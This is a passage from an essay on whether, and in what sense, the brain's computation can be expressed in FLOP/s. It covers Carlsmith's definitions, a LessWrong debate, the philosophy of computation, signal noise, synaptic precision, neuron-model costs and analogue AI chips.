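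The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to has no answer until the person asking says whether the bricks should carry the same load, copy the same shape or cost the same. When Carlsmith started, he expected to find an agreed meaning for the brain's FLOP/s that he hadn't come across. He found several meanings, sorted them into four groups, and wasn't satisfied with any of them.

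One group of definitions uses the fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method. This may be what Moravec had in mind when he wrote about machines "powerful enough to approximate the human intellect". But the brain is only one system that does these tasks, and the minimum depends on the best algorithms that could exist. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent aliens trying to match a person with as few FLOP/s as possible. Knowing how many they needed would tell us little about when human engineers could do the same. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is better evidence about the minimum than a single example would usually be, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

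A natural way to rule out the aliens' programs is to require that the program work somewhat as the brain does. It is hard to say how much resemblance is enough, just as it is hard to say whether birds are reasonably plane-like. It would be arbitrary to stipulate, for instance, that the program must have neuron-like units and binary spikes but needn't have ion channels.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain has a single algorithm that the program could be required to run. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries the algorithm out, so the program could perhaps copy the algorithm and ignore the machinery. But the same system can be described in several ways. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, which can run the video game *Donkey Kong*, can be correctly described in terms of its transistors,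 its logic gates, or its circuits that add. It is unclear which of these a copy must reproduce to play the game "the way the chip does". Two experts Carlsmith interviewed, Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, told him that no single model of the brain is privileged as the right one either.

Christiano suggested testing any definition of this kind on a computer whose speed is known, to see whether it gives that speed. Carlsmith calls this test "One-FLOP-per-FLOP". For the V100 chip, the right answer is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A definition that requires copying the lowest level gives far too high a figure, because simulating the chip's transistors takes many more FLOP than the chip performs. One that requires copying only the highest level can give too low a figure, because the copy can leave out any wasted computation in the chip's program. For a brain, a very high-level description might include only the division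 of labour between the two hemispheres. A program could match that description while doing everything inside each hemisphere by a method that brains don't use.

Nick Beckstead proposed a stricter rule, under which every state of the program, and every step from one state to the next, must correspond to one in the brain. This would exclude the hemisphere trick. Carlsmith thinks a rule like this might work, but it would still need a standard of accuracy and a decision about which operations count as single steps.

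A third approach considers only programs that someone could actually find. These might be the first systems humans build that can do the brain's tasks, the systems a particular training method would produce, or those a search resembling evolution would find. For forecasting, Carlsmith prefers the first human-built systems, because they are what a forecaster wants to know about. The drawback is that neuroscience can no longer settle the question, because the answer depends on which research programmes succeed, what data they have, and what a given kind of training can produce.

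The remaining group of definitions treats the brain as if it were a computer with a speed rating. "Operations per second" is too vague, because the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes across synapses, and counting one but not the other needs a justification. Counting literal additions is not much better. A spike that raises the voltage of a dendrite might count as an addition, but other processes match no single arithmetic operation and take several FLOP to reproduce. Including those processes means estimating how many FLOP a simulation would need again.

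The most interesting proposal in this group measures a machine by the fewest FLOP/s that would cover every useful task an unlimitedly skilled programmer could make it do. This passes Christiano's check, because no programmer can get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of a V100. With a brain, however, one has to decide what counts as programming. If it means talking and reading, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result. If it includes adjusting synapses directly, one also needs a line between using the brain and building a different device. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to draw that line, but he didn't try.

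Carlsmith gives probabilities for one version of the question, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In this version, the program must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. He gives a 45 percent chance that such a program could run on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, 30 percent that it would need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, 20 percent between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹, and 5 percent more than 10²¹. He is more confident that 10¹⁵ is enough when the program doesn't have to resemble the brain, which is consistent with these estimates because dropping a requirement cannot raise the minimum.

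### Analogue, noisy and clockless

Critics also point out that brains are analogue, noisy and possibly chaotic, and that they have no central clock. Carlsmith replies, as he does to the complaint that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, that his estimates leave open how the brain does its tasks.

Weather forecasting shows why this is a good reply. The atmosphere has no clock and does no arithmetic, and air moves continuously and chaotically. Forecasters still simulate it with floating-point arithmetic, and they can say how many FLOP/s a forecast at a given resolution takes. That figure measures the computation the simulation needs, so it is meaningful even though the air isn't digital.

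But the reply assumes that an ordinary computer can do these tasks at all. Carlsmith says that scientists widely share this assumption and that he won't defend it. He names the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose among those who reject it. A reader who agrees with them has no reason to accept any FLOP/s figure, however large.

The reply doesn't put an upper limit on the number of FLOP/s either. A continuous physical process might use almost none of a neuron's resources and still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to reproduce. Carlsmith lists this among his reasons for leaving a 5 percent chance that the neuron-by-neuron program would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. So the brain being analogue doesn't rule out an estimate, but it could still turn out to be a good reason to doubt a low one. That depends on how precisely the brain's voltages and timings have to be copied,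 which the next section discusses.

The number of FLOP/s needed to match a brain also depends on the computer's design. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone pointed out that the brain keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its processing. A conventional computer that keeps the two apart may need many more operations to find and update the right values. An estimate that assumes ideal memory leaves out these extra operations.

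The reply also gives up the claim that a brain equals a number of FLOP/s. If two things are equal, either can stand in for the other, but a sufficiency estimate covers only one direction. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might be able to do a person's work, but a person could not do the computer's work, which might be a quadrillion multiplications in one second. We don't rate the atmosphere in FLOP/s just because a supercomputer can forecast rain, and on this reasoning we shouldn't rate the brain in FLOP/s either.

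### Synapses and gas particles

Jacob Cannell and Max H, two users of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI, argued over this last point in 2023. Cannell had written a long post claiming that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, an argument about energy that a later section examines. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a post by an admirer who couldn't judge the technical claims, offered money for in-depth reviews of them. In the discussion that followed, Max H objected to Cannell's premise that the brain probably performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per second at low to medium precision.

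Max H objected that a FLOP/s rating describes what a whole system can do on demand. If a chip does a million FLOP/s, then every second a user can give it any two million numbers the format allows and get back a million products one second later. Nobody can do this with a brain. Its synapses may look like multiply-add units over a limited range of inputs, but that only makes multiply-adds a good model of them.

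Max H compared the brain to a container of gas. Suppose that simulating the gas particles in real time takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that someone has proved no simulation can do it with fewer. The particles still aren't doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting each collision as a "particle operation" wouldn't make the gas a computer, and he thought counting synaptic events had much the same problem.

Cannell answered that a synapse, unlike a gas particle, does a recognisable job. It stores a weight, in effect multiplies the incoming signal by that weight, passes on the result, and adjusts the weight as it learns. A chip running a neural network does the same with low-precision numbers. He did not think it mattered whether a synapse would meet an engineer's specification for a multiplier, so long as it did equivalent work.

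Max H had also argued that the brain might waste much of this work, since one could probably remove many neurons without changing what it computes. Cannell replied that a student's first experiment on a GPU can be wasteful too. The student's network may be far too big, and the chip may spend most of its time multiplying by zero, but people still quote the chip's full speed. How well a program uses the chip depends on the software. In Cannell's view, the brain also has a certain capacity for synaptic operations, and how much intelligence it gets from that capacity is a separate question.

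The comparison with the GPU is weaker than it looks. People quote the chip's full speed despite the student's bad program because they can load a good program and measure the difference. No one can run that test on a brain to check whether it can do 10¹⁵ useful multiply-adds. Cannell instead estimates the brain's capacity by adding up its parts, and the same method applied to the V100's transistors overestimated that chip's capacity by a factor of 200,000.

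Calling the rest "software" also requires a boundary between software and hardware. Cannell puts the brain's inborn architecture and learning rules on the hardware side and its acquired knowledge on the software side. But a brain stores much of what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, which are the components he is counting, whereas a GPU's arithmetic units stay the same whichever program it runs. The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) describes a recent paper that goes further, arguing that biological computation has no clean division between software and hardware.

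Max H's standard is stricter than the one engineers use. A chip that can run only one design of neural network still gets a rating in operations per second, although its owner can't choose which numbers it multiplies together. Max H himself noted that some chips have permanently fixed pairings. Fixed wiring therefore doesn't rule out a rating for the brain, and Cannell added that the brain's wiring isn't fixed, since brains grow and shrink their synapses. The brain still lacks the other half of the standard, which is known accuracy over a known range of inputs. Experiments could in principle establish that for a synapse, but the result would be a rating in noisy synaptic operations, and converting it to FLOP/s would take a further argument.

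Max H eventually withdrew, saying correctly that the two were mostly talking past each other. He denied that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in the sense that a chip does. Cannell mainly defended the idea that a synapse's work is equivalent to about one low-precision operation, which can be true even if Max H is right. A comment in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a follow-up to the prize, makes a distinction that would have helped them. It praises Carlsmith for estimating what it takes to *model* the brain rather than trying to compare the "amount of computation" in brains and processors.

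### What a physical system computes

Cannell complained that Max H's argument would work equally well against a GPU or a pile of rocks, because calling any object a computer means mapping a piece of logic onto a piece of physics. Philosophers have worried about such mappings for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If someone records its state at each second and labels each state with the next step of any program, the rock has run that program under that labelling. John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the molecules of the wall behind him must match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

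If this were all there was to it, asking how many FLOP/s a brain performs would be pointless, because we could assign any number to the brain, just as we could to the rock.

The usual reply, which David Chalmers among others developed, is that an object computes something only if its states would also have changed in the right way for other inputs. A calculator that has just multiplied 6 by 7 would have shown 48 if someone had pressed 8 instead of 7. The rock's labels cover only what happened, not what would have happened with a different input. The rock also contributed nothing, because whoever wrote the labels had to work out the program's steps first.

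That is very close to Max H's demand that a FLOP/s rating hold for arbitrary numbers, and it shows where his gas comparison goes too far. Unlike a rock or a box of gas, a synapse responds to its inputs in a way that resembles weighted addition, regardless of who is watching. If its weight had been larger, the same spike would on average have moved the voltage more, and a second spike would have added to the effect of the first. The philosophical reply therefore supports part of Cannell's position, that neurons compute, but it doesn't show that they do floating-point arithmetic.

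Philosophers disagree about what kind of computation the brain performs. Maley (2022) argues that without empirical criteria, whether a brain computes "remains a matter of perspective". He draws his criteria from real computers, including old analogue ones, and concludes that the brain literally is a computer, though probably an analogue one. Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar (2013) argued that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue but a kind of its own. A digital computer processes strings of digits according to which digit is in which place. Spikes are all-or-nothing, as digits are, but neural computation seems to depend on their rate and exact timing, which both vary continuously. An analogue computer works on continuous signals, but a train of spikes is a series of separate events. The paper that SelfAwarePatterns describes calls neural computation a hybrid of digital and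 analogue.

Under all of these views, neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain literally performs zero FLOP/s, unless we count sums a person works out on paper. This is a problem for anyone who wants to say how much computation a brain contains, or to compare its FLOP/s per watt with a chip's. Any such figure depends on the rate someone chose for converting synaptic operations into FLOP.

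The sufficiency claim is unaffected, because it isn't about what goes on inside the brain. The simulation claim is also unaffected, provided that whoever makes it says what the simulation has to reproduce. A forecaster can still draw Moravec's chart, with computers and the brain on the same axis, but a computer's point shows how many FLOP/s the machine can supply, while the brain's point shows someone's estimate of how many a job requires. That estimate can fall whenever a programmer finds a way to do the job with fewer.

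## Analogue signals and digital arithmetic

A dendrite's voltage can take infinitely many values between −70 and −69 millivolts, but a computer that stores it as an 8-bit number has only 256 values for the whole voltage range. Some critics conclude that no number of FLOP/s could be enough to match a brain. The philosopher Paul Churchland wrote in 1995 that digital machines have "a potentially severe limitation" because they work only with rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), and Penrose argued that people can do things that no digital machine can compute. In *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, Eliasmith (2000) describes both arguments and replies that real signals contain noise.

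Spike timing illustrates this reply. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second on average. If the receiving cell can time each spike to within 5 milliseconds, the timing can carry at most five or six bits per spike. Timing to within 10 microseconds raises the limit to 14.7 bits. Each further tenfold improvement adds 3.3 bits, so a spike with an exact arrival time could carry infinitely many. But travelling along 10 centimetres of axon shifts a spike's timing at random by a few microseconds, and synapses add more variation (see the next section). Eliasmith cites measurements by Fred Rieke and colleagues in which timing spikes more finely than about 0.4 milliseconds did not improve the reconstruction of the original stimulus. At that resolution each spike carried about three bits.

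His argument shows that a finite number of bits can describe a neuron's signal as finely as another neuron can read it. It doesn't show that the brain is digital, with a time step of about one millisecond, as he concludes. A noisy telephone line is still analogue, because noise limits how many values a receiver can tell apart but doesn't divide the signal into separate states or restore it to one of them, the way a logic circuit does.

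### How many bits a noisy signal carries

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, gave a formula for the number of bits:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the largest number of bits per second that a channel can carry reliably. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power divided by the noise's power. The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is equally strong at all frequencies.

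Suppose a voltage varies at frequencies up to 1 kHz and its amplitude is ten times that of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so S/N is 100. The capacity is 1,000 × log₂(101), or about 6,660 bits per second. Describing a signal of this bandwidth completely takes 2,000 samples a second, so each sample carries 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about ten levels.

A much cleaner signal would not carry vastly more information. If the amplitude were 1,000 times that of the noise, each sample would carry about ten bits. The capacity is infinite only when there is no noise, which no physical circuit achieves. Analogue circuits have unbounded precision in theory, as *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) points out, but noise, imperfect components and changes in temperature limit it in practice. Neurons seem to be noisier than the example. *Recent Development in Analog Computation*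 (Xue, 2015) cites measurements that put the brain's signal-to-noise ratio between 1 and 10. If those are ratios of power, a sample carries between 0.5 and 1.7 bits.

A computer that stores each sample as an 8-bit number would therefore add a rounding error much smaller than the noise already there. However, Shannon's formula gives only how much information a signal can carry, not how many operations a neuron performs on it or how many a computer would need to reproduce those operations.

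### How precisely the brain sets a synapse

The computer also has to store synaptic weights, and researchers have measured their precision, at least indirectly. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, studied the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, in adult rats. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so they used the volume of the spine head, the bulb at the end of a dendritic spine, as a stand-in for strength. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct all 449 synapses in a block of tissue about 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres.

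In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses connected the same two neurons and had received the same spikes. Whatever rule the brain uses to adjust synapses should have made them the same size, so any difference shows how imprecisely the brain applies the rule. Across 17 such pairs from three rats, the typical variation was 8.3 percent of the average size. For synapses that shared an axon but were on different dendrites, it was 39 percent.

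The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many different sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in perception experiments. With 8.3 percent variation, each size must be about 17 percent larger than the one below it, which gives

log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

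Distinguishing 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26. A threshold of 76 percent would give 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

Later estimates are lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, depending on the population, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Its figure for spine volume in the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, which differs from 4.7 because the paper uses a different method of estimating information. One reason to expect a lower figure is that 26 sizes carry the full 4.7 bits only if all are equally common, and most of the spines that Bartol and colleagues measured were small, with a few very large ones.

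An ordinary AI chip can handle the precision in any of these estimates, but the spacing of the values matters as well as their number. The 26 synapse sizes are separated by equal ratios, roughly as floating-point numbers are. A scale with equal steps, fine enough for the smallest synapses, would need about 350 levels, or 8.5 bits, to cover the same range.

A single spike can't convey the weight this precisely, because a synapse often fails to release any transmitter. If it releases transmitter 10 percent of the time, about 1,300 spikes must arrive before averaging reduces the random variation to 8.3 percent. At one spike per second, that takes 22 minutes. If it releases transmitter 50 percent of the time, it takes 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. So a computer might need five bits to store a weight but could compute each transmission with much less precision.

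These results come from a small sample in one region of the rat brain, and size is only a proxy for strength. The true precision could also be higher than 4.7 bits, since measurement errors would make matching synapses look less alike than they are.

### Networks with perfectly exact weights

If a network's weights were exact, what it could compute would depend on what kind of numbers they were. According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021), a network with whole-number weights is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. With rational weights, it is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that networks with real-valued weights, whose digits can go on forever without a pattern, are more powerful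 than Turing machines. With enough time, such a network can compute any function from inputs to outputs, including functions that no computer program can compute.

The extra power comes from answers stored in a weight. The answers are to a numbered list of yes-or-no questions that no program can answer in general. The weight's first decimal digit is 1 if the answer to the first question is yes and 0 if it is no, and each later digit gives the answer to the next question in the same way. To look up an answer, the network multiplies the weight by ten, removes the digit that has moved in front of the decimal point, and repeats until it reaches the right digit. The network does not compute the answers, so they have to be in the weight from the start, and nobody knows how to put them there.

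Noise also makes the look-up fail, because each multiplication by ten multiplies any error by ten. Suppose the weight is 0.1011010… and noise adds 0.0004, making 0.1015010…. The network reads the first three digits correctly and then gets a 5 instead of a 1. It could read the weight many times and average the results, but each extra digit would take about 100 times as many readings.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a tiny amount of noise reduces an analogue network to a finite automaton. Noise blurs nearby values together, so the rest of the network can reliably distinguish only a limited number of values for each neuron. A network with a limited number of neurons therefore has a limited number of distinguishable states. A year later, Maass and Sontag showed that with bell-curve noise a network can't even do everything a finite automaton can. Such noise is occasionally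 very large, so at every step it may put the network in the wrong state. If the input is long enough, the network loses the information about how the input began.

These proofs remove the advantage Churchland saw in real numbers. They put the brain in much the same class as an actual digital computer, which also has a fixed amount of memory and so a fixed number of states. They don't show how big the computer must be, and they don't refute Penrose, whose argument relies on undiscovered physics.

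### Work that physics does in one step

A more modest objection, and one harder to dismiss, is that physical processes can do in one step what takes digital arithmetic many steps. When electric currents meet on a wire, the total current is their sum, because charge is conserved. A neuron with 10,000 active synapses adds up their currents in this way, while a computer needs about 10,000 additions. The neuron's membrane also leaks charge, so its voltage decays exponentially, and a program would have to calculate that decay.

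*Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) compares analogue and digital addition in yeast cells. To add two quantities, an analogue circuit needs only two genes that produce the same protein. Their outputs mix, and the total amount of protein represents the sum. A digital circuit that adds 10-bit numbers in the same cell would need 163 logic gates.

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) counts the operations that different models need to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The last column of the table scales these counts up to a brain with 10¹¹ neurons.

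| Model | Time step (milliseconds) | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 | 72 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 0.25 | 120 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Wilson | 0.25 | 180 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Morris–Lecar | 0.1 | 600 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
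| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The integrate-and-fire model takes four arithmetic operations to update the voltage and one comparison to check whether it has reached the threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires calculating exponentials, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations each, and it takes ten steps per millisecond to trace the shape of each spike. None of these counts includes synapses or the branching of the dendrites.

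Izhikevich compared the models by how many of 20 features of real neurons they could reproduce, such as firing in bursts or pausing before the first spike. The integrate-and-fire neuron reproduces only a few of them, and he calls it one of the worst models for simulations. His own model can reproduce the firing patterns of all known types of cortical neuron. But he tested the models with simple pulses of current, so the comparison doesn't show which firing patterns a brain needs in order to see or plan.

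The models differ by up to a factor of 240 in the FLOP they need, partly because of how the program solves the equations. If Izhikevich's model ran in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, as Hodgkin–Huxley does, it would need about 130 FLOP per millisecond instead of 13. Hodgkin–Huxley would then need about 9 times as many FLOP as Izhikevich's model, rather than the 92 times in the table. Izhikevich recommends shorter steps when his model fires chaotically.

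Accounting for analogue signals therefore raises the estimate for the brain but keeps it finite. Even with a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, the estimate stays close to the top of Carlsmith's range. It would still be too low if the brain relies on physics that these models omit, especially in the dendrites, which a later section discusses.

This objection can also go too far, since simulating the transistors of a V100 takes far more FLOP than the chip itself performs. Likewise, the FLOP needed to simulate a neuron's physics indicate how much useful work the neuron does only if the brain uses the details being simulated.

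### Why precision is expensive in analogue circuits

Analogue circuits can use physics to add and multiply in a single step, but most computers are digital because high precision takes far more energy in an analogue circuit. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) explains this for circuits that store values as charge on a capacitor. Heat adds random noise to the voltage, and each extra bit of precision requires halving that noise. Because the noise falls only with the square root of the capacitance, the capacitor has to be four times as large and uses four times as much energy.

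If each extra bit of analogue precision takes four times as much energy, going from 8 bits to 16 takes 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as much. For the same change, a digital adder needs about twice as many stages, so its energy use roughly doubles, and a digital multiplier needs roughly four times as many parts.

*Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) builds on this difference to develop a general theory of which kind of computation needs fewer resources. In Xue's summary, the resources needed rise exponentially with precision in analogue systems and polynomially in digital ones. Sarpeshkar explains why in later work on yeast. An analogue circuit carries all the bits of a value on one wire, so that wire has to be almost free of noise if there are many bits. A digital circuit spreads the bits over many wires, so each wire needs only enough precision to separate 0 from 1. When only a few bits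 are needed, however, the digital circuit uses many gates to do what the analogue one does with a couple of parts.

The number of bits at which digital arithmetic becomes more efficient than analogue depends on the system and the resource being measured. In Sarpeshkar's yeast calculation, digital addition starts to use less power at about 10 bits and fewer protein molecules at about 8 bits. If each gate could work with a tenth as many molecules, the power threshold would drop to about 7 bits. For electronic circuits that run neural networks, Murmann puts the threshold at roughly 8 bits. He also finds that the advantage of analogue circuits nearly disappears at one bit, because digital circuits for one-bit numbers are very simple.

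Sarpeshkar prefers a mixed design, in which several analogue units of moderate precision each handle part of a calculation and exchange digital signals, which stop errors from building up. He describes an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers with four analogue units, each precise to 4 bits. He thinks the brain probably works in a similar way, with analogue sums in each neuron and spikes between neurons. The low precision of synapses fits this idea, but it doesn't prove that the brain's design evolved for this reason.

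The low precision that makes analogue computation efficient also makes it easier to reproduce on a digital computer, which can use numbers with fewer bits but still needs just as many operations.

### How analogue AI chips get a speed rating

Engineers already rate some analogue machines in operations per second. Many analogue AI chips use a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on its wire. A converter turns each total into a digital number.

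Murmann's group built a related design that uses capacitors and one-bit weights, with 1,024 rows and 64 columns. Each use of the whole array computes the result of 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 multiply-adds. Chip makers usually count a multiply-add as two operations, so an array of this size used a million times a second would be rated at 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per second. That rating is the number of operations a digital chip would need to produce the same result, but each column wire in the array adds all its inputs at once.

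As with digital chips, the rating also needs a stated precision. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) converts analogue noise into an equivalent number of bits. Rounding a value to fewer bits causes larger errors, and the equivalent precision is the number of bits at which these errors have the same variance as the noise. By this rule, random noise of 1 percent of the full range is equivalent to just under five bits.

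Trained neural networks can tolerate this level of noise. According to Murmann, they can often run on numbers of four bits or fewer, and engineers can make them more tolerant by adding noise during training. Xue describes an analogue chip from 2015 that learned to extract features from images, which could then be classified about as accurately as with floating-point software. Its peak efficiency was just over 10¹² operations per second per watt, but it ran on 11.4 microwatts, so it performed only about 10⁷ operations per second.

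More recent analogue chips have reached much higher precision by correcting their own errors. In October 2025, Zhong Sun's group at Peking University reported a system that solves sets of equations with memory cells that store only three bits each. It finds a rough solution, calculates the error, and uses it to improve the solution. After several rounds, the answer is precise to 24 bits, about as precise as 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The group demonstrated this on 16 × 16 grids of numbers, far smaller than those in a large AI model. J. Joshua Yang's team at the University of Southern California has also combined low-precision analogue devices to get high-precision results. Yang told the university's engineering school that this approach has "orders of magnitude higher efficiency" than digital hardware.

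A chip's rating depends on the precision of the operations its maker counts. If a chip needs several rounds of low-precision steps to produce one 24-bit answer, its rating is much higher when the maker counts every step than when the maker counts only finished answers. Either figure can be valid, as long as the maker states which it is.

A machine can have a meaningful rating in operations per second without doing digital arithmetic, as analogue chips do. But the designers of these chips know what each column of the chip is supposed to calculate and can check its output against the exact answer, whereas nobody has such a specification for a neuron.

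## Randomness in the brain and in computation

A program that adds 0.2 to −70 gets −69.8 every time, but a synapse that receives the same spike twice may raise the voltage by 0.2 millivolts the first time and not at all the second. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are too high if many of its spikes only repeat one another so that this noise averages out, but they could be too low if the randomness is useful to the brain and a computer would have to reproduce it.

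### Ion channels and failed releases

An ion channel is a protein, and heat makes it open and close at random. In a large cell, the random openings of many channels average out, so the giant axon of the squid, which can be a millimetre wide, behaves almost deterministically. But the axons that make most of the local connections in the cortex are about 0.3 micrometres wide. Only a small current drives the front of each spike along them, so random channel openings can change the spike's speed. In simulations of an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the arrival times of identical spikes differed by around a millisecond, far more than the few microseconds mentioned in the last section. The thinnest axons in any species are about 0.1 micrometres wide. In a thinner axon, a single channel opening by chance could set off a spike, which would make the axon useless for sending messages.

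Synapses are noisier still, and most spikes that reach one release no transmitter, according to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020). For one type of large cortical neuron, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance of release at about 50 percent in slices of tissue and about 10 percent in a living animal. When a synapse releases transmitter, the size of the response typically varies by more than 20 percent, because the sacs that hold the transmitter contain different numbers of molecules and open at different distances from the receptors.

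Not all variation is noise. An animal may be more alert on one trial than on the next, or a neuron may be receiving signals that the experimenters don't know about. A meaningful signal can also look random, as a compressed computer file does to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. To find out how much of the variation is noise, researchers have to control what a neuron receives.

### When spike timing is reliable

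In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex with drugs and injected the same current directly into single neurons up to 25 times. With a steady current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at nearly the same moment each time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. Small differences then accumulated, and by the last spike the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds.

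They also tried a current that fluctuated rapidly, as the combined input from many synapses does. When they repeated the same fluctuations, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation in time of less than a millisecond. A likely reason is that a sharp rise in current pushes the voltage through the threshold quickly, so a little noise hardly changes when it crosses. With a steady current, the voltage approaches the threshold slowly, and the same noise can make the spike much earlier or later.

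So the part of the neuron that generates spikes is quite reliable. But Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately excluded synapses, the noisiest part of the system, from their experiment.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from living rats instead, in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to, and each of those can cause more. From this amplification, they calculated that the voltage of a cortical neuron must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

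They argued that with that much noise, the exact time of a single spike can't carry much information. The cortex could overcome the noise with large, sudden inputs, but they found very few in their recordings. They concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, the kind von Neumann described, which depends on how often neurons fire.

Nolte and colleagues measured the effect of noise in a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's state at one moment and restarted it twice, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. They diverged this quickly mainly because synapses sometimes failed to release neurotransmitter or released it spontaneously. Randomness in ion channels added little.

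The model was also chaotic. When two runs used the same random numbers, adding a single spike to one still made them completely different. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had this effect.

Yet some neurons in the model fired at almost exactly the same times on every run when the researchers gave it a recorded pattern of signals from the thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex. The thalamus supplied at most 7 percent of the connections to the neurons in any layer, and connections within the cortex helped spread the reliable timing. Nolte and colleagues concluded that the same circuit can be chaotic without a stimulus and precise when responding to one. They gave the model identical input each time, which a real thalamus wouldn't do. But *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and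 colleagues, 2015) reports something similar in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in brief bursts just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is mathematically possible for a whole number.

The FLOP/s estimate depends on which of these codes the brain uses. If only average firing rates matter, a program can track groups of neurons, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 10¹⁸ for individual spikes. The evidence from touch suggests that this shortcut would lose information, at least in the parts of the cortex that handle the senses.

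### A hundred synapses and one rough value

Suppose a spike arrives at each of 100 similar synapses, and each synapse independently releases transmitter with probability 0.3. On average 30 of them release it. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6

so about two times in three the number is between 26 and 34. If only 90 spikes had arrived, the average would have been 27, which the receiving neuron could hardly tell from 30. If neighbouring values have to be two standard deviations apart, the neuron can distinguish about seven levels between no spikes and 100. That is just under three bits.

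The synapse-counting formula counts 100 synaptic operations for this one rough value, including the 70 or so that had no effect. Whether a computer would need all 100 depends on whether the synapses carry the same message. If they do, the repetition only serves to overcome noise, and a computer could use one reliable connection. If each carries a different message, such as the brightness of a different patch of an image, the computer still has to add 100 numbers, however noisy the total is.

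So we can't tell from noise alone how far to reduce the estimate. The finding that local networks of thousands of neurons vary along only about ten dimensions suggests a good deal of repetition. But averaging 100 signals reduces their independent noise by a factor of ten without reducing any noise they all share.

The number of operations a program needs to reproduce the noise depends heavily on its method. It could draw a random number for each of the 100 synapses, which would take more than 1,000 operations at about ten per draw. Or it could add up the synapses' average effects, add up how much noise they should produce, and make one random draw with that much noise, which takes a little over 200 operations. If the synapses all carry the same message, the program needs only one connection and one draw, or perhaps 20 operations.

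### Uses for randomness

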